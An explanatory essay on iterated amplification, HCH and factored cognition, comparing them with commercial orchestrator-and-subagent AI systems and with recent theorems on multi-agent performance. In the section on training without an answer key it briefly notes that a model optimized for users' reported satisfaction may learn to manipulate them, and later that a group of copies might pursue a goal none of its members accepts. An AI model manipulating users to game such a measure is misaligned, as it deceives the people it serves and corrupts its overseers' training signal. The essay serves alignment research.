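# Copies of a strong model and trees of limited overseers: what AI orchestrators can show about iterated amplification

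## Two ways to divide a problem among copies

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on problems that people can neither solve nor reliably judge. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set it out in blog posts starting in 2016 and, with two colleagues, in a 2018 paper. Its premise is that many limited workers, each with a small piece of a problem, can together reach an answer that none could reach alone. A model then learns to give such answers directly, and the improved model helps with harder problems.

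AI companies now sell systems that resemble amplification. In these systems, a language model splits a task, passes the pieces to other running copies of itself and assembles the results. It is risky to draw conclusions about amplification from the success or failure of these systems, or to draw conclusions about them from amplification. Amplification combines several separate claims, of which "coordinated copies beat one copy" is only the most modest, and the workers in the two structures usually have quite different relationships to the task.

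### Humans consulting HCH

The idealised version of the scheme is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared on 29 January 2016, asks the reader to picture a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give to Q if he had the machine to hand. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on down. If H^M(Q) stands for Hugh's answer to Q when he has access to a machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

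M(Q) = H^M(Q) for every question Q.

The definition is circular, and Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the post, asked where the recursion stops. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh: if he forwards every question unchanged, no copy ever does any work, but if he answers the questions he can and splits the rest, the recursion ends. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for each separately. The copy given the first lemma might ask for three smaller ones, and so on until a copy receives a lemma short enough to prove directly. Each copy then returns its proof to the copy that asked for it. Christiano conceded that where questions do not shrink like this, more than one machine can satisfy the equation, and that ruling out the bad ones would take extra work.

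Christiano meant HCH first as a definition and later as a design. He considered it the best available way to state precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be. But his post doesn't limit how long each Hugh may think, and without a limit, dividing the problem matters much less because one Hugh could keep working on it. A later commenter, Rafael Harth, suggested treating HCH as a family of schemes that vary in the choice of human and the time each one gets.

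The research organisation Ought made the time limit central. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which the reader has 15 minutes, a computer, and up to 100 assistants. The assistants are copies of the reader with the same ability and the same 15 minutes, but they run so fast that their answers seem to arrive immediately. This single step of amplification turns 15 minutes into about 25 hours of thought. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the total is 10,101 sessions, or roughly 2,500 hours. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces, each done by someone who does not see the whole.

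Each worker in such a tree, whether a person or a call to a model, is a node. A node is limited if it could not do or understand the whole task alone, because it lacks the ability, the time or a view of the full problem.

The setup has to assume that the assistants answer instantly. If they took real time, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out, the entire tree would have to finish within the 15 minutes given to the person at the top. An experimenter with real people could stop that person's clock, but then the person would get extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and bring in a fresh worker, who continues from written notes. The taxonomy also distinguishes the tree from a relay, a simpler arrangement in which each worker gets the problem and the previous worker's partial answer. HCH is the tree with no limit on the number of calls.

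Estimates of how much a tree of short efforts could achieve are guesses. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, proposed ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions to ask. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could also pass along pointers to material they had not read, but said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

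### From the tree to a training loop

Nobody has an unlimited supply of Hughs. Iterated amplification tries to approximate the tree by training a model, one layer at a time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, begin with a human expert H and a model X that at first answers at random. They write Amplify^H(X) for the system that consists of H and several copies of X. It works as follows:

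1. H reads a question Q and poses a subquestion that would help with it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H sees the answer and poses another, up to a fixed number k.
4. H writes an answer to Q in the light of the k subanswers.

This stage, amplification, combines many calls to one agent, under some coordinator, into a system that does better than a single call. In the next stage, distillation, X trains on the pairs of questions and final answers until it can give such answers directly, without subquestions. The improved X then becomes H's helper, and the two stages alternate.

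A simplified calculation shows why this might be worth doing. Suppose distillation were perfect. After one round X would match H working alone, because random helpers are no help. After two rounds it would match H with k helpers as good as H, and after n rounds it would match a tree of

1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)

people. With ten subquestions per question, four rounds stand in for 1,111 people. Yet answering a question in any round takes only one session with H and ten calls to X, because the lower layers are already inside the model. Real distillation loses something each time, and Christiano and colleagues expect the amplified system to be only "modestly smarter" than X at any moment, with X chasing a target that moves. They also train a second model to imitate H's part, so that H need not take part in every training question. They tried the loop on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written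 program in place of the human.

The tree divides a problem into subquestions to produce training data. The finished model need not work the same way, and X may well learn to treat a problem as a whole.

Christiano and colleagues compare their loop with the one behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. In AlphaZero, search finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network learns from them. The rules of a game decide who won, but no such rules settle a question about public policy. Instead, the way H picks subquestions and weighs their answers implicitly defines what counts as a good answer. The method therefore depends on one assumption, that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement, since ten copies that together do ten per cent better than one still give X something to learn from.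 The copies need not run at the same time.

### Orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator is a model instance that divides a task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. A subagent is an instance that works on one piece and reports back. Each has its own context, which is the text it can see while it works. Sending pieces to several subagents at once is often called fan-out. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delegation, describes the standard arrangement, in which a subagent is responsible only for its own subtask, works in an isolated context and returns a concise summary. In the benchmark's tests, every agent, main or subordinate, was limited to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), 100 steps of interaction and two hours.

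Orchestrator and subagent are roles, and the same model can fill both. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes each by its instruction, context, tools and model. The orchestrator differs in its tools, which let it delegate and finish instead of acting on the task directly. In the multi-agent feature described in OpenAI's developer guide, subagents share the root agent's model and tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the general-purpose subagent also inherits the main conversation's model and all its tools, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Users can choose otherwise, and Anthropic recommends sending some tasks to a cheaper model.

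The companies give mostly practical reasons for delegating. Subagents can work in parallel, and the search results and logs they read stay out of the main conversation. OpenAI's guide describes suitable tasks as ones with independent parts "that a single agent would complete sequentially". The main difference from Ought's thought experiment is that the person there could not finish the job by working through the pieces in order, because the 15 minutes would run out long before the end.

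These trees are also shallow. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding tools, which range from Aider, with no subagents, to Claude Code, whose subagents can start their own. In May 2026, *Subagents*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, listed a default of one layer below the main agent and warned that deeper nesting costs more and behaves less predictably. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code allows at most three layers and, by default, twenty subagents at a time. OpenAI's multi-agent feature has no fixed depth limit, but by default it runs at most three subagents at once.

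### Comparing two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues' example problem is a city's choice between two designs for a public transit system. Human snap judgements may be far from the best choice, and data on how a design turns out take about ten years to arrive. Their appendix splits the question into three (which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each) and divides the first two further. The outline lists 28 questions on four levels and ends with an ellipsis.

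If each question goes to a copy of the same person, and each copy has Ought's 15 minutes, the outline takes seven hours of work. The copy at the top has no time to read two long design documents, so she asks her three questions. The copy who receives "compare the total cost" asks four of her own, about construction, maintenance, non-financial costs, and how to trade costs now against costs later. The copy assigned construction asks which past projects are comparable and how this one differs from them. Near the bottom, someone looks up a figure. Copies pass the answers back up, shorter at each level. The copy at the top receives three answers and must decide how many minutes of waiting time justify a given sum of money, though she has seen almost nothing of either design.

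An orchestrator with four subagents, all copies of one strong model, might assign one subagent to passengers' needs, one to money, one to disruption and landscape, and one to risks. Each can open the documents. A context of 128,000 tokens holds very roughly 200 to 300 pages of ordinary prose, so two designs of a hundred pages each may just fit. Each subagent can also search for comparable projects, run calculations and return a page of findings. The orchestrator then writes the recommendation. Any of the five could have attempted the whole comparison alone, but it would have taken longer, and clutter from the earlier steps might have made the later ones worse.

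Suppose one design includes a tunnel that raises the construction cost but keeps the main shopping street open. In the tree of people, the copy pricing the tunnel and the copy estimating disruption don't see each other's work. The person at the top learns of the tradeoff only if both copies happen to mention the tunnel in their short answers and someone above them notices the connection. The orchestrator's subagent for money has read the full design, so it can see the tradeoff itself.

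OpenAI's guide includes a small version of almost this task. It lists "Comparing multiple proposals" as one use, and its sample code compares a six-week, medium-risk proposal with an eight-week, low-risk one, using one subagent for each. In one version, the developer's instructions also tell the root agent to look up the first proposal itself and check the final comparison against it. An orchestrator can spot-check its subagents because it can do their work itself. The woman at the top of the tree could also check one small fact, but she could not redo any large branch.

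The table adds a column for the late rounds of iterated amplification, when X has become strong.

| | HCH, with a time limit | Iterated amplification, late rounds | Typical orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of a node relative to the task | An able person with far too little time for the whole | Copies of X may outdo H; H could not do the task alone | Each copy could usually attempt the whole task |
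| Time and context | Short, for example 15 minutes; own question and the subanswers to it | X answers each subquestion directly; H may see only small parts of the material | In MS-Eval, 128,000 tokens, 100 steps and two hours per agent |
| Depth of the tree | No limit in the ideal | One division per round; depth builds up over the rounds | Often one to three layers |
| Who coordinates | Each person, for their own subquestions | H, or a model trained to imitate H | Usually the same strong model |
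| What the result is for | An answer, which also defines the person's considered judgement | A training signal for X | An answer or finished work for the user |
| Who defines a good answer | The person, through the way the copies split and combine | H, in the same way, with no outside measure | The user's request, any available tests, and the model's earlier training |

### What the copies have in common, and what they do not

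Orchestrators and amplification both divide a problem among copies of one model or person. Everyone in HCH is Hugh, and Ought's hundred assistants are all copies of the reader. Amplification is often misdescribed as combining many different minds into something new, in contrast to orchestrators, which clone one model. The two structures actually differ in how strong each copy is relative to the task.

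Whether a copy counts as strong or limited depends on the task, so the same system can fall on either side. A second OpenAI page, also titled *Subagents*, gives the example of a document several million tokens long, which Codex can split into smaller problems. No single copy can hold the whole document, so each subagent is limited in how much of the material it can see, however able it is otherwise. In the two transit designs, the same subagents are not limited. Anyone using an orchestrator as evidence about factored cognition therefore has to ask what one copy could have done alone on that task.

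Amplification starts with weak workers, since X is random at first, but the loop is meant to make X strong. Christiano and colleagues expect H's job to change from supplying answers to coordinating copies of X, and say a sophisticated X might even take over choosing the subquestions. By then the human is the weakest part of the system, which reverses the usual cost-saving arrangement in orchestrators, where a strong model directs cheaper ones. The contrast between strong copies and limited workers is therefore sharpest with HCH. Much of it disappears in late rounds of iterated amplification, where the remaining differences are that a weaker party is in charge and that the answers go back into training.

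The orchestrator's machinery also dates back to at least October 2016, when Christiano described amplification in terms of a "leader" and its subagents. In his simplest scheme, the leader gets a hint from one copy of itself before it acts. In the next, the leader can create a new agent, copy an existing one, question any of them, and then act on the replies. He then extended this so that every agent can create its own agents, the leader can copy itself once it has built up useful context, and all of them have a large external memory.

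Most of these moves now have commercial counterparts. The hosted actions in OpenAI's guide let an agent create a subagent, send it messages, give it further work, wait for it or interrupt it. The leader that copies itself corresponds to the "fork". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* explains that an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts fresh, while a fork inherits the whole conversation so far. The delegation tool reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a similar option. The external memory resembles the file system that coordinator and subagents share in OpenAI's guide to agent sessions. It lets workers pass on data too large to read in a message, such as the list of a million items in Ought's example, by pointing to it.

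Christiano wanted to use this machinery to turn any policy, meaning any rule for responding to what an agent observes, into a better one, and then to improve the result in the same way. The starting policy could even do nothing, with a human doing all the work of the first step. An orchestrator instead applies the machinery to a model that other kinds of training have already made strong, and unless someone trains on the results, the next request goes to the same model.

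## What amplification claims, and what would test each claim

Iterated amplification depends on five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The table lists each claim and the kind of result that would support or undermine it.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinated copies beat one copy | Several coordinated copies score higher than one copy on questions with known answers | No way of coordinating the copies raises the score |
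| 2. A group can do what no member understands | Workers who each fail to understand a problem solve it together, without a plan from someone who does | Results level off short of a solution as more workers join, or someone shows why they must |
| 3. Repeated rounds keep adding ability | New rounds still improve the model after it has passed the human who started the process | Gains shrink to nothing while harder questions remain |
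| 4. A limited overseer can supply a training signal without an answer key | A model trained on the overseer's judgements improves when experimenters score it against hidden answers | The overseer's approval rises while the hidden score stalls or falls |
| 5. Good conduct of the parts carries over to the whole | Large groups of well-behaved workers do harm no more often than one such worker | Harm results from runs in which every worker behaved acceptably |

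### A gain of any size

The first claim is that a human coordinator can get several copies of X "to perform better than a single copy of X". Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption. The collaboration can be inefficient as long as it helps "at all". Their evidence is that human organisations often outperform individuals, and they expect copies of X to be easier to manage than employees because the copies have no careers or rival interests to protect.

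This proviso affects which experiments count. An equal-budget comparison allows a single agent and a group the same total computation. Suppose one copy scores 60 on a test, ten coordinated copies score 66, and a single copy with ten times the usual number of tokens scores 70. Anyone paying for the tokens should choose the long single run. But this result doesn't refute claim 1, because a model that scores 60 can still learn from the group's answers, even if it would learn more from the long run. If a group loses an equal-budget comparison, that is evidence that dividing the work is a poor use of money, but only weak evidence against amplification.

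The assumption also specifies a human coordinator. If a strong model successfully coordinates its own copies, that shows their work can be combined, but a person who understands the copies' answers less well might still fail to combine them.

### Reachability and obstructions

A common illustration of HCH is a house-hunter with an army of clones. The house-hunter has hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of features to check in each neighbourhood. One clone looks up prices in one neighbourhood, another looks into safety, and others combine the reports. The clones then pick a winner through a knockout tournament. This saves a lot of time, but any of the clones could understand every step. Claim 2 extends to problems that no member of the group understands.

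In October 2016 Christiano proposed some vocabulary for how far amplification can go. Take a class K of policies that people can run cheaply, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can represent. Write A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise. Write A⁺ for the amplified version of A, which may call A many times. In Christiano's example A takes one second and A⁺ may take a day. A policy C is reachable from A if there is a chain of policies in K

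A = A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ = C, with Aᵢ⁺ ⪰ Aᵢ₊₁ at every step.

Each step amplifies a policy that takes little compute to run, then replaces the amplified policy with another low-compute policy that is no better. In iterated amplification, distillation does the replacing. Christiano hoped that every policy in K could be reached this way from the policy that does nothing. A commenter objected that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so a chain of these steps can exist even if no one has a method for finding it.

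An obstruction is a division of K into a lower and an upper part such that amplification never lifts a policy in the lower part to the level of any policy in the upper part. In Christiano's artificial example, his brain contains a random function that turns any string of bits into a 0 or a 1, and the only way to evaluate it is to read him the string at one bit per second. If amplification lasts N seconds, he can never answer for a string of N + 1 bits, however many rounds are run, because the function is random and answers for shorter strings don't help. This doesn't matter if the function is noise, since other noise would serve as well, but if it encodes how to make accurate predictions, a system without it may lose to competitors that have it.

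Researchers can look for obstructions to amplification without training a model. If amplification starts from the do-nothing policy, the result after any number of rounds is a computation made of calls to people, and under mild assumptions the sequence of results approaches something very like HCH. So if no arrangement of people, each with limited time, can do a task, no amount of amplification of those people can do it.

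### A relativity textbook by people without calculus

Christiano used this reasoning to construct a hard case, in which copies of a person who has never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy lasts one day. The obvious plans all need at least one copy who understands relativity, and it may be impossible to teach this person relativity in a day. The understanding would have to be spread over many copies, none of whom has it individually. Yet some copy still has to write each sentence, and the sentences have to explain the theory correctly. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem. He thought the most interesting obstruction to study was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

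Claim 2 is trivially true if someone gives the workers a program to run. Ought points out that workers who can delegate and pass on pointers to unread data can carry out any computation. Each worker could perform one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Enough people who don't know calculus could therefore run a program that writes a superb relativity textbook, but the program's author would already have done the hard part. For amplification to work, the copies must figure out how to write the textbook themselves by thinking about small questions they understand.

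### Inventing an algorithm one day at a time

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano with a similar problem. He imagined copies of a smart agent that each run for at most one day, starting with knowledge of concrete arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how such copies would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the network's error (how its slope changes from point to point). For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries, but the method gets the information it needs without writing out the table.

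Yudkowsky wanted an example that no simple human metaphor could explain. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment. In it, a man who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese that he doesn't understand. Yudkowsky could not see how small agents would add up to one large understanding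 unless they were in effect running the code of a general AI that they did not understand, in which case their good intentions might have no influence on what the code did. He also doubted that people with an IQ of 90, living one day each, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. He did not propose testing amplification on Hessian-free optimization, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought amplification could do things that looked harder to him. Before starting, he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what would and would not work. He thought they disagreed about how far people can break up cognitive work, and he wanted to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed.

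Their exchange left claim 2 open. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect failure but had not proved that an obstruction exists, and Christiano had not described what the copies would do from day to day.

### Three million person-years

Christiano came closest to a numerical forecast when he guessed, in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, what cousin_it's ten-level tree of one-day thinkers could do. Adding up the levels gives the number of days behind its three million person-years:

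1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111 person-days.

A billion of those days, 90 per cent of the total, belong to the bottom level, where people answer questions but can't ask any.

The person at the top receives ten answers. Each answer draws on 111 million person-days of work, or roughly 300,000 person-years. If she works for eight hours and spends half of them reading, she has 24 minutes per answer. Everything useful in that work has to reach her in a form that someone who doesn't know calculus can use within 24 minutes. Everyone else above the bottom level has the same constraint.

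Christiano guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, but his guess depended on which human filled it and on the use of pointers. Pointers would help because the person at the top could give an assistant a theory without reading it and ask whether some sentence agreed with it. But Ought warns that it is hard to reason about a large computation when nobody sees more than a small part of it, probably for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve with local thinking. A tree that could reason well about its own work could repair its mistakes, but it may need that ability from the start.

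cousin_it, who thought one day too short for learning calculus, asked Christiano to describe a typical day at each level. The thread contains no such description. Extra levels would not remove the doubt, because they add more days without making any of them longer. If calculus takes a month to sink in, the tree never contains a person who has had that month. Written notes have to do the work that a month of practice does in one head.

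The amount of thought required is a smaller issue. One supporter of Christiano's programme estimated that a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection. That is about 660 times the work in the ten-level tree, and three more levels would supply it. The supporter assumed that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller and easier ones. Yudkowsky's example casts doubt on that assumption, because some of the smaller insights may still take more than a day.

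### Copies that already know the subject

Suppose an orchestrator gives each of twenty copies of a current language model one chapter of a relativity textbook, and the book turns out well. Every copy learned calculus and relativity in training, so any one of them could have written the whole book with enough time. The experiment may show that dividing the work improved the book or sped up the writing, which bears on claim 1. It can't show that a group is able to do what no member understands, because every copy already understood the subject.

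A bad textbook would be equally uninformative about claim 2. The chapters might use conflicting notation, or three of them might explain the same experiment. Faults like these come from poor handoffs between competent authors, so they are little evidence of whether people who lack an understanding could build it together. Telling each copy to act as if it had never heard of calculus would not fix the test, because its knowledge would still influence which questions it asked and which answers it trusted.

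The person who divides the work counts as a member of the group. If a physicist writes the outline and people who don't know calculus fill in the pieces, someone in the group understands the whole. A proper test needs workers who have failed to solve the problem alone, have not seen its solution, and divide it up themselves. Experimenters can come close to this with people by giving each person only a few minutes.

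The same model copies could test claim 2 on a different task, if no single copy could do it alone. A document too long for one copy's context partly meets this condition. But if the document is a long list of simple records, the only obstacle is that no copy can see all of it at once. Christiano's textbook is a harder case because the workers also lack the concepts needed to understand it.

### The predictor's ceiling

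Claim 3 is that repeated rounds keep adding ability. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), divides this claim into two assumptions. The first is that above some threshold of general capability, a person could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants of similar intelligence. The second is that at least some human experts are above that threshold.

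Small gains from coordination do not guarantee this. If the first round adds ten points to a model's score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, every round satisfies claim 1, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about a neural network that plays the board game Go and finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. Someone could train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, then run that network for longer still. If the original network's play eventually stops improving with more running time, the procedure stops improving at the same level, because it has no outside score to show what the network is missing. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, since he expected people to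 converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

The machine that does the learning sets another limit. *Humans Consulting HCH* defines a version of the tree that someone could build with a prediction algorithm P. This system, HCHᴾ, outputs P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. An experimenter can collect training data for it by having a person consult HCHᴾ and recording the answer. Asking P to predict the ideal tree is different, because nobody can record the output of an endless tree of people. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement.

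HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, because each of its answers is P's prediction of what a well-advised human would say. Christiano did not know whether such systems would even be as capable as their learning algorithm. His intuition was that HCHᴾ probably would not be, and that a related system that learns to maximise a human's evaluation, rather than to predict the human's words, probably would be.

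The ceiling applies to what the trained system can say in one direct answer, so many copies of a model may still do better than one call to it. Suppose a model gets Ought's example question, "What is 351 × 5019?", wrong in one attempt but can reliably multiply 5019 by 300, by 50 and by 1. Three copies return 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and a coordinator adds them to get 1,761,669. The extra computation let the group do something that a single call could not, and amplification depends on this being possible.

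If the model then trains on many such answers, it may learn to multiply 351 by 5019 directly. Here the ceiling does apply, because the model can absorb the group's ability only if its architecture and training procedure can produce a model that has it. The learning algorithm sets this ceiling, and a particular model may be far below it. In reachability terms, the learner determines the class K of policies that take little compute to run, and claim 3 concerns how much of K the process can reach.

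If nobody trains on an orchestrator's results, what the group can do depends on its budget, its tools and how well it divides the work, and is not limited by the predictor's ceiling. More computation may still not help, for instance if every copy makes the same mistake.

### Training without an answer key

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label pictures or judge whether a car is driving well. For other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, a person can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor judge it. Developers often train on something measurable instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a model optimized hard enough for that measure may learn to manipulate the users. Claim 4 is that a limited overseer helped by copies of the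 model can supply a better signal for these tasks.

Experimenters can't score a model on questions with no known answers, but they can choose questions whose answers they know, keep those answers out of training, and use an overseer who demonstrably can't answer alone. When OpenAI announced the 2018 experiments, it considered tasks beyond human scale too hard for a prototype.

The overseer also has to keep up with what the model has learned. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to say exactly what that requires. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, E₂ the model's, and E those of an onlooker. The overseer dominates the model, from the onlooker's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

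E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The onlooker accepts the overseer's estimate even after learning the model's. If the overseer estimates that a tunnel will cost 400 million and the model's estimate is 600 million, an onlooker who knows both figures expects about 400 million.

That standard is hard to meet. Suppose a computer searches through many simple programs and keeps one that labels photographs well. Even if nobody knows why the program works, its record is a good reason to trust its label for the next photograph. An overseer who ignores that label lacks information that the program contains. No fixed overseer can dominate every possible model, so Christiano looks for a family of overseers, each slightly stronger than the model it judges.

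In iterated amplification, the overseer is a person helped by a tree of copies, so claim 4 relies heavily on claim 2. If the model learns something that no single worker can understand, the workers in the tree have to understand it collectively. Christiano wrote that the scheme's ability to scale seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can do arbitrarily complicated reasoning. He doubted that any of the practical designs he listed would meet the standard without additional mechanisms.

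Claim 5 comes from the other two properties that *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists as necessary: amplification and distillation must each preserve the system's alignment with what its overseer wants. High scores are no evidence for this claim, because a group can solve a problem perfectly while pursuing a goal that none of its members would accept.

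## Mathematical arguments about when dividing work helps

Three recent theorems address the first of the five claims, that coordinated copies beat one copy. Two from 2026 imply that a single agent with the same information does at least as well as any group, but one from 2025 implies that a group's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. These results can all be true because each depends on assumptions about how well one agent uses a long context, what resources extra copies use, or whether copies make the same mistakes.

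### Messages made from a context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. It states that processing a signal cannot add information about the signal's source. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that the agents in a group pass to one another. The agents produce M from C, so M = g(C) for some function g, which may involve chance. Then

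I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The same holds for error rates. Suppose the last agent in a group reads only M and chooses an answer by some rule. A single agent with C could write the same messages, apply the same rule and be right just as often, and it might also have a better rule available. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.

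In the transit example, a subagent writing a page about costs might leave out that the tunnel keeps the shopping street open. A single agent with both designs in its context still has that fact.

The argument assumes, however, that the single agent uses every relevant fact in its context, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". They relax this assumption by writing C̃ for the part of C that a real model uses when the context is long or noisy. C̃ and M are both degraded versions of C, and the inequality does not rank them, so a group whose messages preserve the right facts can beat a single agent that overlooks them. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the single agent mostly did better at equal token budgets. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the bound to hold in practice: the total reasoning budget is fixed, and the single agent reasons as well in a long context as in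 a short one.

The data processing inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract an answer. The question "What is 351 × 5019?" determines its answer, so C contains all the information about Y before any calculation. Copies that split the multiplication add no information, yet they can succeed where a single call fails. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this distinction in general terms. The inputs limit how much information is available, and a procedure with limited time and memory may extract far less. More computation can bring it closer to the limit without violating the inequality. Christiano's key assumption is about how several calls compare with one, so the inequality can't refute it.

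### Delegation as a decision problem

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a similar result for a broad class of networks. Agents pass messages forward, without loops, until the last one takes an action A. All of them may see some shared evidence, such as the user's request, and each may also receive evidence of its own, such as the output of a tool. Let D be all the evidence that enters from outside. For any bounded measure of loss ℓ,

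E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(D),

where V(D) is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule can achieve from D.

The theorem's main assumption is that the decision maker who achieves V(D) sees all the evidence, including every tool's output, and reasons from it perfectly. No real model satisfies this assumption. A single copy of a language model is a network with one agent, so the same limit applies to it. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether one copy or ten will come closer to the limit.

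Ao and colleagues also calculate how much is lost when an agent passes on a summary instead of the full evidence. If the last agent has to state probabilities and is scored on their accuracy, the loss is the average gap between the probabilities that the full evidence supports and those that the summary supports. Suppose a subagent studies the two transit designs and finds, equally often, evidence that makes the first design 90 per cent or 60 per cent likely to be better. If it reports only "the first looks better" in both cases, the next agent should estimate 75 per cent. On the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities, the summary raises the expected loss from 0.33 to 0.375. The loss from a handoff therefore depends on what the next agent has to decide. If it only has to choose a design, the summary loses nothing, because the choice is the same in both cases.

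Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 multiple-choice questions, and it answered with 90.7 per cent accuracy when it worked alone. They then set up relays in which only the first agent saw the question and each later agent saw only its predecessor's prose. Accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent with two agents, 43.5 per cent with three and 22.5 per cent with five, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. These relays were unusually harsh. In the three-agent version, the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it. An orchestrator can copy the question into each subagent's instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy delegation usually loses. Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the message. On a subset of 50 questions, a three-agent relay scored 75.2 per cent when it passed on four probabilities and 58.1 per cent when it passed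 on prose.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds that models can struggle even when messages contain everything they need. It separates information lost in communication from failures to select and use evidence. The theorem about delegated networks covers only lost information, because its ideal decision maker always selects and uses evidence correctly.

New outside evidence can reduce V(D), the lowest loss that anyone could achieve. Ao and colleagues prove that an extra check improves the best achievable result only if it adds relevant information that the last agent doesn't already have. Running a program's tests can do this, unlike rereading the program. In a task about 200 fictional entities, giving a single agent a lookup tool raised its accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent. The agent worked alone with and without the tool, so the gain came entirely from the new information.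 When an orchestrator's subagents search the web and the single agent it is compared with doesn't, the orchestrator's better score may also come from new information.

### Several attempts at every step

The theorem on the other side comes from Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of steps in a row, and its width w, the number of skills each step needs. If a copy applies each skill correctly with probability q, it completes a step with probability s = qʷ and the whole task with probability sᵈ. In the group, N copies attempt each step, and an aggregator picks a correct result with probability r whenever at least one copy has produced one. In the form that the proofs use, the group succeeds with probability

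[r(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

If each step requires two skills and a copy is 90 per cent reliable at each, one copy completes a step with probability s = 0.81. Three copies with an aggregator that is 95 per cent reliable complete a step about 94 per cent of the time. On a five-step task, the group succeeds in 75 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent for one copy. On a ten-step task, the group succeeds in 56 per cent of cases, against 12 per cent for one copy.

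Tang and colleagues prove that whenever the group does better than one copy, its relative gain increases with both depth and width. The gain levels off as width increases but grows without limit as depth increases. A group with a large relative gain can still fail most of the time. At 100 steps, the group in this example is about four million times as likely to succeed as one copy, but succeeds in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

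The proof assumes that copies fail independently, that the aggregator can recognise a correct result, and that extra calls cost nothing. Every copy attempts the same step, so the theorem is more about repeated attempts than about dividing work, and a single agent could also make three attempts at each step.

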